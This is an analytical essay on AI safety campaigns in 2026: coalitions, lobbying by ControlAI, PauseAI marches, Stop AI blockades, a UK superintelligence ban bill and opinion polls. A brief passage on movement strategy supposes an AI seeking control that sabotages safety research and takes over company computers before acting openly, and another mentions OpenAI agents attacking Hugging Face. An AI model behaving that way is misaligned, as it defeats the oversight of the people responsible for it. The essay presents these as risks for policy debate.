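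One of the declaration's 33 principles repeats the institute's 2025 demand for a conditional ban on superintelligence. Others would require off-switches and forbid systems that can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve themselves autonomously. Most of the rest concern the present or near future. Companies would have to test chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, label AI-generated content that people might mistake for human work, and avoid exploiting children's emotional attachment. Executives could face criminal penalties for prohibited systems aimed at children or for causing catastrophic harm.

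The principles do not mention extinction, discrimination, the environment or data centres. These subjects were probably the most likely to break up the coalition, since Bannon's followers and civil rights groups want very different things from discrimination law. The principles also set no compute threshold and name no regulator. Signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, which may explain how Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, could join Bannon in signing them.

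The AFL-CIO's technology institute also supported the spirit of the declaration, but published a supplement because it thought work should be central to the debate about AI. The supplement's eight demands begin with stronger labour rights and collective bargaining, and include protection of workers' civil rights. The federation evidently did not expect a general commitment to "shared prosperity" to secure these protections.

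The declaration shows that people who fear extinction can campaign alongside people who fear for their children or their jobs. But it does so by leaving its 33 principles unranked, so a politician could support them all and still not know which to put into a bill first.

### Two marches in London

PauseAI mostly keeps its message to catastrophic risk, but on 28 February 2026 it marched through London with Pull The Plug, the British group that campaigns for citizens' assemblies on AI, and several other groups. PauseAI's invitation described a march by groups with "different concerns and perspectives on AI", although the demand was PauseAI's own, that the heads of leading AI companies publicly support a pause.

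Not every protester was comfortable with the breadth of the coalition. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by a marcher who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI. The marcher took worries about deepfakes and job losses seriously, considered the worry about water "dumb", and left with mixed feelings. For people with these views, joining a broad coalition means marching beside those who would oppose AI even if it were perfectly safe.

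London had two marches that autumn, two weeks apart. PauseAI UK organised the first, on 21 November. The marchers whom Anadolu Ajansı interviewed for *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* all talked about extinction or loss of control. One of them, Chris, called for an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems. He said worries about cybersecurity were important too, but that the most dangerous systems posed an additional risk.

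Pull The Plug and the environmental protest group Extinction Rebellion organised March Against The Machines on 5 December. Pull The Plug's invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and said that women, racialised people and trans people were among those suffering most. It did not mention extinction. The sign-up form offered climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs, but none for AI safety.

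The marchers had similarly concrete concerns. Royle (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, describes 35 people who came by coach from north Devon to oppose a data centre near Great Torrington. Another group wanted housing instead of the data centre planned for a former brewery in east London. A student spoke about graduating into widespread unemployment. Some of these people may also fear superintelligence, and Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us". But a pause on frontier training would not by itself cancel the Devon data centre, which could still run existing models.

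The counts are too vague to show which message drew more people. Anadolu reported "hundreds" on 21 November, while Mills put the number at around 1,000. Royle and Mills both put the December march in the hundreds. Organisers' and sympathisers' counts can differ widely, as they did in February. PauseAI (2026) announced more than 300 marchers and Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* estimated 300 at the peak, but a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered thousands. The lower figure is much more credible, because PauseAI had no reason to undercount its own march.

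PauseAI's crowd probably grew between February and November, but that would not show that a narrow message works better, because Coxon resigned in between. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK in the days around that September's news. An organisation with the same message in a quieter year might have gained very few supporters.

### When the groups would have to choose

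Campaigners can avoid ranking harms until they face a trade-off between them. Suppose Congress considers a bill that heavily fines companies whose chatbots exploit children's emotional attachment. The bill would also stop states from enforcing laws on frontier models, without replacing those laws with federal rules. California, New York and Illinois would lose their safety frameworks, incident reports and audits. The table shows how someone who held each position consistently might respond.

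| Position | Likely response | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction first | Oppose the bill | Strong federal rules on frontier models |
| Present harms first | Consider supporting it | An override that also covered discrimination or privacy |
| Both, with the same cause | Demand the fines without the override | Nothing obvious, if Congress refuses to split the bill |
| Extinction talk is promotion | Support the fines and worry little about the frontier laws | Evidence that companies badly want those laws gone |

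Someone who puts extinction first might admit that the state laws are weak, since none lets an official stop a release, but argue that even a tiny effect on the chance of extinction matters a great deal. If the laws lowered that chance by one in a million, they would save an average of 8,000 of the eight billion people alive today. A children's campaigner could reply that nobody can measure so small an effect, whereas doctors and parents can identify children whom chatbots have harmed. If campaigners may choose a very small probability without evidence, they can make almost any law on extinction outweigh almost any law on children.

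Groups that put present harms first might not all accept the trade either. The AI Now Institute generally objects to federal laws that stop states from going further, and could reasonably fear that Congress would next override state laws on discrimination. If the bill instead licensed frontier models and overrode state laws on children's chatbots, the groups focused on extinction would be the ones tempted to accept it.

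Bannon and the AFL-CIO could take opposite positions on the bill and both quote the Pro-Human AI Declaration accurately. Its signatories want companies to stop exploiting children, which favours the bill, but they also want independent safety standards for AI development, which counts against it. The declaration does not mention pre-emption.

The bill would also be a fair test of the claim that companies talk about extinction as promotion. If they wanted to keep lawmakers occupied with distant catastrophes, they should be fairly content with state laws that deal almost entirely with such risks. But the industry has lobbied for a single set of national rules, and Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws. Companies may be less willing to file reports on extinction risk than to talk about it.

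## How the groups try to win: lobbying, mass membership and disobedience

AI companies have more money than the campaigners and much easier access to ministers. The campaigners differ on how to make up for this because they disagree about why lawmakers do not act. ControlAI assumes that most lawmakers have never heard a serious account of the danger, so its staff brief them in person. PauseAI assumes that lawmakers who accept the argument will still do nothing until voters press them, so it organises voters. Stop AI assumes that governments can ignore orderly protest indefinitely, so its members block doors and go to court.

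| Strategy | Why lawmakers do not act | Main methods | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | They do not know enough | Private briefings, draft bills | Leaders who understand the danger and still refuse |
| Mass membership | They would gain nothing by it | Local groups, marches, emails | Large numbers of supporters who change no votes |
| Disobedience | They can ignore polite pressure | Blockades, trials | Disruption that gets attention but loses support |

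### Briefing lawmakers one by one

Britain is the best place to judge how well lobbying works, because ControlAI has lobbied there longest. It began approaching politicians in late 2024, with about three staff assigned to the work and no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, and had briefed the prime minister's office. By then, 125 politicians had signed the campaign's statement. Ninety-three were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the rest were in the devolved legislatures.

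Nearly half of the politicians who met ControlAI and had not already backed its campaign signed after the meeting. That is a high rate for a group that first contacted them by cold email. But politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who never answer, so ControlAI cannot expect the same rate among the rest. In May, its supporters included only about 7% of MPs.

The statement was also fairly easy to sign. It called superintelligence a threat to national and global security and asked the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, but it did not ask for a ban. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the group turned to prohibition later, once lawmakers understood the subject better.

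lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest in recent British politics. They disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. Their figures partly support them. ControlAI signed up about 94 politicians a year, twice as many as Zero Hour, a small climate campaign that began after Parliament had already adopted a net zero target. But the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, won over 87 MPs in a year, when ControlAI needed 16 months to get about half that number. The People's Pledge had the advantage that 61% of the public already wanted a referendum.

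Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005, went much further than any of these. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and the campaign persuaded 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate law, which Parliament passed in 2008. The campaign had far more staff than ControlAI and worked on a subject that most people already took seriously, but it is still evidence that lobbying works better when many people support it.

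ControlAI's British subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails, which brought in an estimated five to ten signatures. A briefing was far more likely to produce a signature than an email was, but the emails took little staff time and may have made some politicians more willing to accept a meeting.

Some signatories later took action in Parliament. In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a cybersecurity bill amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

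The government rejected this "kill switch" in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same model remained available or someone developed it elsewhere, according to a BBC report reposted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is a good objection to relying on a British switch alone, but a minister might still need one to stop AI agents that were running in a British data centre and attacking British hospitals.

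ControlAI is using the same method elsewhere. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

### Alex Sobel's bill

On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI that would ban superintelligence. An earlier draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines the superintelligence it would ban as any AI that could seriously damage British security by subverting, displacing or getting around the armed forces, the police, the intelligence services or the government.

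Unlike the Sanders–Casar bill, this definition doesn't raise the question of which humans to compare an AI with. But a prosecutor would have to prove that a system could defeat an army it had never fought.

The draft would be easier to enforce against earlier stages of the work. It lists four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. It would not be a crime if a model already had these skills when the law took effect, but a developer who deliberately made it materially better at one of them could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

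The draft would also ban automated AI research when the AI materially influences goals or methods that no person approved before each stage. A laboratory would break the law if its agents chose their own experiments without this approval. The ban would apply to at least one frontier developer, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

Sobel told MPs that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", Pinsent Masons reported. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher time for a short speech but does not guarantee a proper debate. Bills introduced this way very rarely become law. The next stage was set for Friday 13 November, and on a Friday a single MP can usually block a bill that the House has not had time to debate.

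ControlAI therefore needed the government. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to seek an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included fifteen former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) had reported three days earlier that the government was willing to explore narrower measures on national security.

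| Step in Britain | Result |
|---|---|
| Meetings with politicians, to May 2026 | More than 160 |
| Signatories to the call for binding regulation | 125, of whom 93 at Westminster |
| Co-sponsors of the shutdown amendment | 11 MPs |
| Signatories to the September letter for a ban | More than 70 MPs and peers |
| Government support for the ban | None |

Support seems to shrink as the request gets more demanding. The numbers are not strictly comparable, though, since different people may have signed each document and ControlAI may have had little time to collect names for the letter.

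ControlAI's harder problem is that it has mostly persuaded people who do not run the government. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. In the technology department's meetings, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. ControlAI had targeted backbenchers, so this comparison exaggerates its failure. But a minister who backed a ban would have to explain it to the companies she meets every week, which is a greater risk than a backbencher takes by signing a letter.

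On 30 November Burnham warned that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes what he wants from the G20: AI that people can correct, developers who report risks and incidents, independent checks, and protection against misuse. His proposal, which he hopes to call the Manchester Compact, does not include a ban.

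ControlAI can claim some credit, since its September letter had asked Burnham to use the G20. He cited the AI Security Institute and his conversations with the heads of AI laboratories, who were probably more persuasive than backbenchers. He now accepts much of ControlAI's account of the danger but has not accepted its remedy. That casts some doubt on a strategy based on the idea that lawmakers mainly lack information. Burnham may doubt that a British ban would work, or think that voters do not want one badly enough.

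### PauseAI's organised voters

PauseAI thinks the campaign for AI safety lacks support from voters. Its 2026 strategy, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, is by Matilda da Rui and the group's chief executive, Maxime Fournes. They describe a conference at the European Parliament in February where Saskia Bricmont, a member, agreed with them but asked for more public support. One politician's explanation is weak evidence, since asking for public support is also a polite way to refuse. Burnham's position makes Bricmont's explanation more believable.

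Da Rui and Fournes think a treaty to pause AI would need five conditions:

1. The public makes it clear that leaders will gain by signing.
2. Influential people and experts agree that pausing is responsible.
3. Several major powers want a pause enough to make refusing unattractive.
4. Lawyers and engineers have a workable agreement ready.
5. Someone can turn a sudden event into political action before attention fades.

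PauseAI offers to work on public pressure, political will in several countries, and readiness for a sudden event. It mostly leaves expert agreement and treaty drafting to others. Da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme from the American activist Bill Moyer, who thought a movement needs citizens who make its concerns respectable, reformers who work inside institutions, rebels who force the issue onto the agenda, and "change agents" who organise the majority. They count ControlAI among the reformers and PauseAI as a change agent. PauseAI holds protests to show how many people care, not to disrupt anything.

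In practice the roles overlap. PauseAI's British branch got more than 60 politicians to sign a letter in August 2025 accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving the government's AI testing body access to it. A few months later, the company gave the body access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK thinks the letter helped, and the timing fits, though Google may have planned to give access anyway. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety that December thanked two PauseAI staff or volunteers for helping him prepare, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Safety*.

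PauseAI did all this cheaply, spending less than $600,000 in its first three years while spreading to more than 15 countries. By mid-2026, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. It grows by having organisers train new organisers, who then start their own groups. An online tool lets supporters send personalised emails to politicians in under a minute. The French branch has more than a hundred paying members and its own staff.

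A volunteer who commented on the strategy described a small chapter where experienced members join newcomers at their first meeting with a politician. The volunteer admitted that it was hard to measure which actions worked. This is a general weakness of the strategy, since ControlAI can count signatures but nobody knows how many emails it takes to change a minister's mind.

The British branch estimates that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. Starting from 300 marchers in February 2026, attendance would reach about 730 in November at that rate. Estimates of the actual November turnout ranged from hundreds to about 1,000. The branch imagines a march of a million people that forces the prime minister to open negotiations. At the same rate, attendance would reach a million near the end of 2032. Many of PauseAI's own supporters expect superintelligence well before then,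 so the strategy depends heavily on an event that makes attendance grow faster.

Coxon's resignation was such an event, but most of the people who then signed up with PauseAI UK did not march in November. If 20,000 had signed up and all 1,000 marchers were among them, one in twenty came. Many supporters live far from London, and signing up online takes seconds, but da Rui and Fournes had also warned that they lacked the staff to absorb newcomers. At the time they had enough money to last until October, and they asked for $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to carry out their plans, or $3.5 million to expand much faster.

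### What could go wrong with a mass movement

PauseAI has published a list of ways it could fail. People might think that a pause would only help China, or that PauseAI simply hates technology. Local groups could drift away from its aims, violent people could attach themselves to it, and it could absorb money that would do more good elsewhere. Its main defences are to ask only for an international treaty, to avoid general attacks on AI, and to make every chapter accept a code of conduct and a licence to use the name. The central organisation can withdraw that licence.

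PauseAI US shares the name but is outside that system. Several readers of the strategy complained that it covered the American group in only one sentence, as a distinct organisation with different leaders. One said that nobody could judge PauseAI without knowing how the two had developed together. A PauseAI staff member promised a fuller account but wanted time to get the history right. PauseAI could withdraw its endorsement of the American group, but it has no licence to revoke. A politician who gets an angry message from one group may easily blame the other.

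Some critics think the approach is premature. An answer to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* accuses the group of copying the climate movement without the scientific consensus that supported it, and compares this to holding a climate protest in the middle of the nineteenth century. Expert concern about AI has grown since, though experts still agree far less about AI than about climate change. But the comparison also supports starting early, because a climate movement that began in 1850 might have found the problem much cheaper to solve.

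Another objection is that the sudden event might come too late, because an AI that was trying to take control would have good reason not to kill anyone until it had won. It might first sabotage safety research and gain control of a company's computers, neither of which would bring a million people on to the streets. PauseAI could reply that less capable systems will make visible mistakes earlier, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. That attack attracted attention, but it took an employee's resignation to bring in thousands of supporters.

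*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that safety organisations have hardly tried activism. When its author checked, little more than 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* blames the demands. It is hard to get many people to march to ask chief executives to promise a pause if everyone else pauses too. PauseAI's demand is conditional because a pause by one company would achieve little, so a catchier demand would probably be worse policy.

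### Breaking the law peacefully

The philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. People who practise it usually stay to be arrested. Sitting in front of an office door and waiting for the police fits the definition, but cutting a data centre's power cable at night and running away does not, because the act is secret. Attacking a person doesn't fit either, whatever the motive, because it is violent. A hunger strike on a public pavement is usually legal, though activists often treat it as part of the same tradition.

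Stop AI's members have repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. The blockades barely delayed OpenAI's work. Stop AI held them mainly to get publicity and, eventually, a trial. In November 2025 an investigator for the public defender walked on to a San Francisco stage where Sam Altman was speaking and served him with a subpoena to testify. Stop AI presented the coming trial as a chance for ordinary jurors to consider whether AI threatens humanity with extinction.

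Its members hoped to rely on the defence of necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. In California a defendant has to prove six things:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. She really believed that the act was necessary.
5. A reasonable person would have believed it too.
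6. She had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

If Stop AI's members argued necessity in court, they could easily prove that their fears were sincere. It would be much harder to show that they had no legal alternative, because ControlAI and PauseAI pursue the same general aim without breaking the law. A prosecutor could also point out that sitting in a doorway for an afternoon does not prevent superintelligence. For reasons like these, judges in American climate cases have often refused to let jurors consider a necessity defense.

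Juries can be more sympathetic. In 1999 Greenpeace activists in Norfolk, England, destroyed part of a field of genetically modified maize. The following year a jury acquitted all 28 of criminal damage after they argued that they were protecting neighbouring crops. They relied on a different defence in English law and had removed the actual plants they considered dangerous. A closer equivalent in AI would be to destroy a model or the computers running it, but Stop AI would then lose much of the sympathy it gets for sit-down protests.

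In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices for about a month. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, began another outside Google DeepMind in London but stopped after about a week for medical reasons. He wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, to say he would halt the release of frontier models if other companies did the same. Neither company agreed to stop. Hunger strikes tend to work best when the authorities would be blamed for a death, as they might be for a prisoner's. A company can more easily avoid blame by saying that a protester outside its offices is free to eat.

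### Violence and how the groups responded

Stop AI's worst crisis involved its other founder, Sam Kirchner. In November 2025 the group said he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to its money. It also said he had made remarks renouncing nonviolence, and that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company staff. It expelled him and warned the police and the companies. OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside, and Kirchner disappeared.

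Stop AI acted responsibly once it recognised the danger. But a group cannot control what someone does after it expels him, and a small group has few ways to notice trouble early. A group that asks people to risk arrest to prevent the end of the world will also attract some who are desperate.

Five months later, someone allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home, which PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned. Under its strategy, PauseAI treats any association with violence as possibly catastrophic for the movement and commits to disowning any group that advocates violence, even one that shares its aims.

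Critics can argue that condemning violence is not enough, because somebody who hears from an activist that a company will probably kill their children may conclude that attacking the company is self-defence. Activists should take this seriously, especially since Transformer found widespread enthusiasm online for young men who attack chief executives. But that does not mean they should hide what they believe. Doctors who warn that a polluting factory is killing people are not responsible if someone burns it down, provided they describe the evidence fairly and offer lawful ways to act.

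Violence would also fail by the campaigners' own reasoning. They say that competition drives companies forward, so if an executive were injured, the company would appoint another and its rivals would continue. A treaty needs the cooperation of governments, which would find it much harder to work with a movement they associated with terrorism. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty does allow states to attack a secret data centre as a last resort. Such an attack would be dangerous too, but unlike a lone attacker, governments would act under published rules and answer to other governments.

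### Do radicals help moderates?

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It can help moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole movement look extreme. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two experiments in which 2,772 people read about fictional animal rights and climate groups. Participants liked a moderate group more when another group in its movement used radical tactics. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

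A real protest gave a similar but weaker result. The British climate group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Markus Ostarek and colleagues, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), surveyed about 1,400 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to support Friends of the Earth more. The share who supported Friends of the Earth rose by less than three percentage points, and without a comparison group the researchers could not be sure that the blockade caused the rise.

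The effect on the radicals themselves is usually worse. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found in several experiments that tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property lowered support for the people using them. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) found that peaceful American civil rights protests in the 1960s raised the Democratic vote among white people living nearby, while violent ones lowered it, perhaps by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election.

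These findings suggest that Stop AI's blockades could help PauseAI even if they made Stop AI unpopular, but only if people can tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth had been famous in Britain for half a century when Just Stop Oil appeared, but few people could explain the difference between PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI, and two of Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI. Blockades are therefore more likely to hurt moderate groups in AI than in climate politics, and violence is likely to hurt all the groups.

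Activists also cite the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who found that hardly any movement failed once 3.5% of the population had actively taken part. In Britain this would be about 2.4 million people. Chenoweth studied campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence, so the figure may not apply to a campaign for a treaty. Such a campaign could win over Britain with fewer people, and the treaty could still fail because of China.

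Europe's experience with genetically modified crops may be a closer parallel. Greenpeace lobbied, consumers complained and activists pulled up plants, and from 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new modified crops, even though the technology was profitable and many scientists considered the crops safe. But supermarkets had also stopped stocking the food because shoppers disliked it. More than a billion people use AI, so campaigners cannot expect much help from consumers.

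### Asking staff to leave

Some campaigners try to influence the companies' employees as well as lawmakers. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company could lose time as well as reputation if many of them left. Coxon's resignation raised public awareness more than any march had.

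But if only the most cautious employees left, the company would keep those who are less worried and have fewer people inside who could notice and report a dangerous result. Some employees have stayed and spoken out. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, the OpenAI researcher who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely wrong (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind said that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

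A public resignation probably does most good when the person has something specific to reveal or when many leave together. Staff who are considering resigning have a reason not to wait too long, because as AI does more of the research, a company will need its researchers less and a threat to resign will put less pressure on it.

### Who pays for the movement?

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. They included Encode, which had campaigned for California's law on frontier models, and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company, and OpenAI wanted to know whether he was backing its critics. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a demand for records, including his private messages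 about the California bill.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, so it was reasonable to ask who funded the group. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them. Kwon's point about funding was fair, but it hardly explains why OpenAI needed messages about a state law. Answering a subpoena can cost a small nonprofit a large part of its budget, even if it has nothing to hide. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

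Many in the industry share the suspicion behind the subpoenas, that a few rich donors have manufactured a movement that looks like a popular one. Some of the groups do have rich backers. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among ControlAI's backers. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, got much of its wealth from a single gift of cryptocurrency, nominally worth more than $600 million in 2021, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

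A movement can have wealthy backers and still be genuine. A manufactured campaign would hide its donors or pay people to express views they did not hold. These donors are publicly known, and most of PauseAI's members are unpaid. Fournes worked for it full-time for two years without a salary. Money from the Future of Life Institute also cannot explain why Memphis residents objected to gas turbines. The donors have no obvious way to profit, either. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, so a ban on superintelligence could cost him a fortune.

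A more modest version of the charge, that donors decide which existing opinions get professional staff, is harder to answer. Without donors, ControlAI could not have sent three people to brief Parliament for 16 months, and MPs might have heard less about extinction and more about problems such as software that rejects job applicants. The industry has the same advantage on a larger scale, as its 530 ministerial meetings show. Governments could help people judge both sides by making companies and campaign groups disclose their large donors and whom they lobby. That would also give companies less reason to subpoena the information.

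## Public support and elections

When critics say that a few rich donors are behind the campaigns, campaigners can point to polls in which most people agree with them. But a public mandate takes more than agreement. It depends on four claims:

1. Most people agree with what the campaigns demand.
2. They understand what they are agreeing to.
3. They care enough to vote on it.
4. Politicians respond.

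### Most Americans think AI is moving too fast

In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same figure from February. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a January poll of registered voters that asked about the use of AI.

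| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 2026 | About 60% | About 30% | 6% | – |
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

In Pew's poll, 16% were not sure, while AP-NORC's three main answers add up to 99%. The share who said "too fast" was nearly identical in both polls, so people with no firm opinion may tend to say the pace is fine when encouraged to choose. Opinion could also have changed in the seven months between the polls.

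Democrats and Republicans differ little in their views on the pace of AI development. YouGov (2026), polling for the Economist from 29 May to 1 June, found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Giving any of these answers does not commit a person to a policy. A nurse may be tired of her hospital's new software and have no opinion about training runs. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) highlights another AP-NORC finding, that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. PauseAI and OpenAI would both agree with them, so this answer does not imply support for a particular policy either.

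The Future of Life Institute's poll of 29 September to 5 October 2025 covered a position closer to a campaign demand. Axios reported that three-quarters of respondents wanted strong regulation of AI. The poll also found that 64% opposed developing superintelligence until it was safe and controllable, including some who thought nobody should ever build it. The institute's condition is hard to disagree with, since few people would say they wanted an unsafe superintelligence.

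In 2023, about 60% of Americans supported the institute's call for a six-month pause, according to Roussel and colleagues. A ban with no end date is a much larger request, yet almost the same share supported it. Perhaps most people want both, or they may have been expressing a general unease about AI and would have agreed to almost any proposal to slow it down.

Polls test support for regulation more strictly when they ask people to accept a trade-off. In spring 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. They preferred the rules by 80% to 9%. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which was founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. The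 result is therefore hard to dismiss as a product of a safety group's funding. But Gallup did not tell respondents how much slower development would be, and keeping safety rules is much less drastic than a halt.

### Knowledge, cost and China

Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American adults in March how much they felt they knew about AI. They answered "a great deal" (14%), "a good amount" (31%), "just some" (34%) or "hardly anything" (19%). Just over half therefore said they did not know much, though people can misjudge their own knowledge.

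How much people know about AI matters more for some demands than for others. They do not need to know how a model works to decide that a company should not risk their lives without permission, but they would need to know more to choose between a licence and a limit of 10^25 operations. They also have clearer views on nearer dangers. Seven in ten respondents thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

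Support for data centres can depend heavily on the cost and location specified in a poll question. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 37% of people would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town.

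A pause on frontier AI would also have drawbacks, and support would probably be lower if a poll question mentioned a delayed cancer treatment than if it mentioned only safety. The most important missing detail may be whether China would slow down too. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought competing with China was highly important, well below the shares for human control and protecting workers. But people rated each goal separately, so they could favour both a slowdown and an American lead. The poll does not show how many would still want to slow down if China refused. They would face that choice under an American ban without a treaty, the kind of ban that critics such as ITIF find easiest to attack.

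Support for slowing AI is also poor evidence of support for public ownership. Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and in the AP-NORC poll 67% of adults disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI. People who doubt that the government can regulate AI companies may not want it to own half of each one. A citizens' assembly might appeal to them more, since its members would not be politicians.

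### Opinion in other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many other countries. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. About the same share of Italians said so, but only 16% of South Koreans did.

The difference between the United States and China looks even larger. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of people in China thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the country as a whole. Some may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

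These polls suggest that campaigners should not assume American opinion is typical, especially if the "public buy-in" needed to lift the proposed ban on superintelligence has to come from the whole world. The polls do not show that the Chinese public would oppose a treaty against superintelligence, since people can like AI products and still want such a treaty.

### Few people put AI first

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act. In November 2026, estimates of salience depended heavily on how pollsters asked about it.

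In the NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Lundry). But in an October NBC poll, only 3% named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI ranked last among the factors driving people's votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

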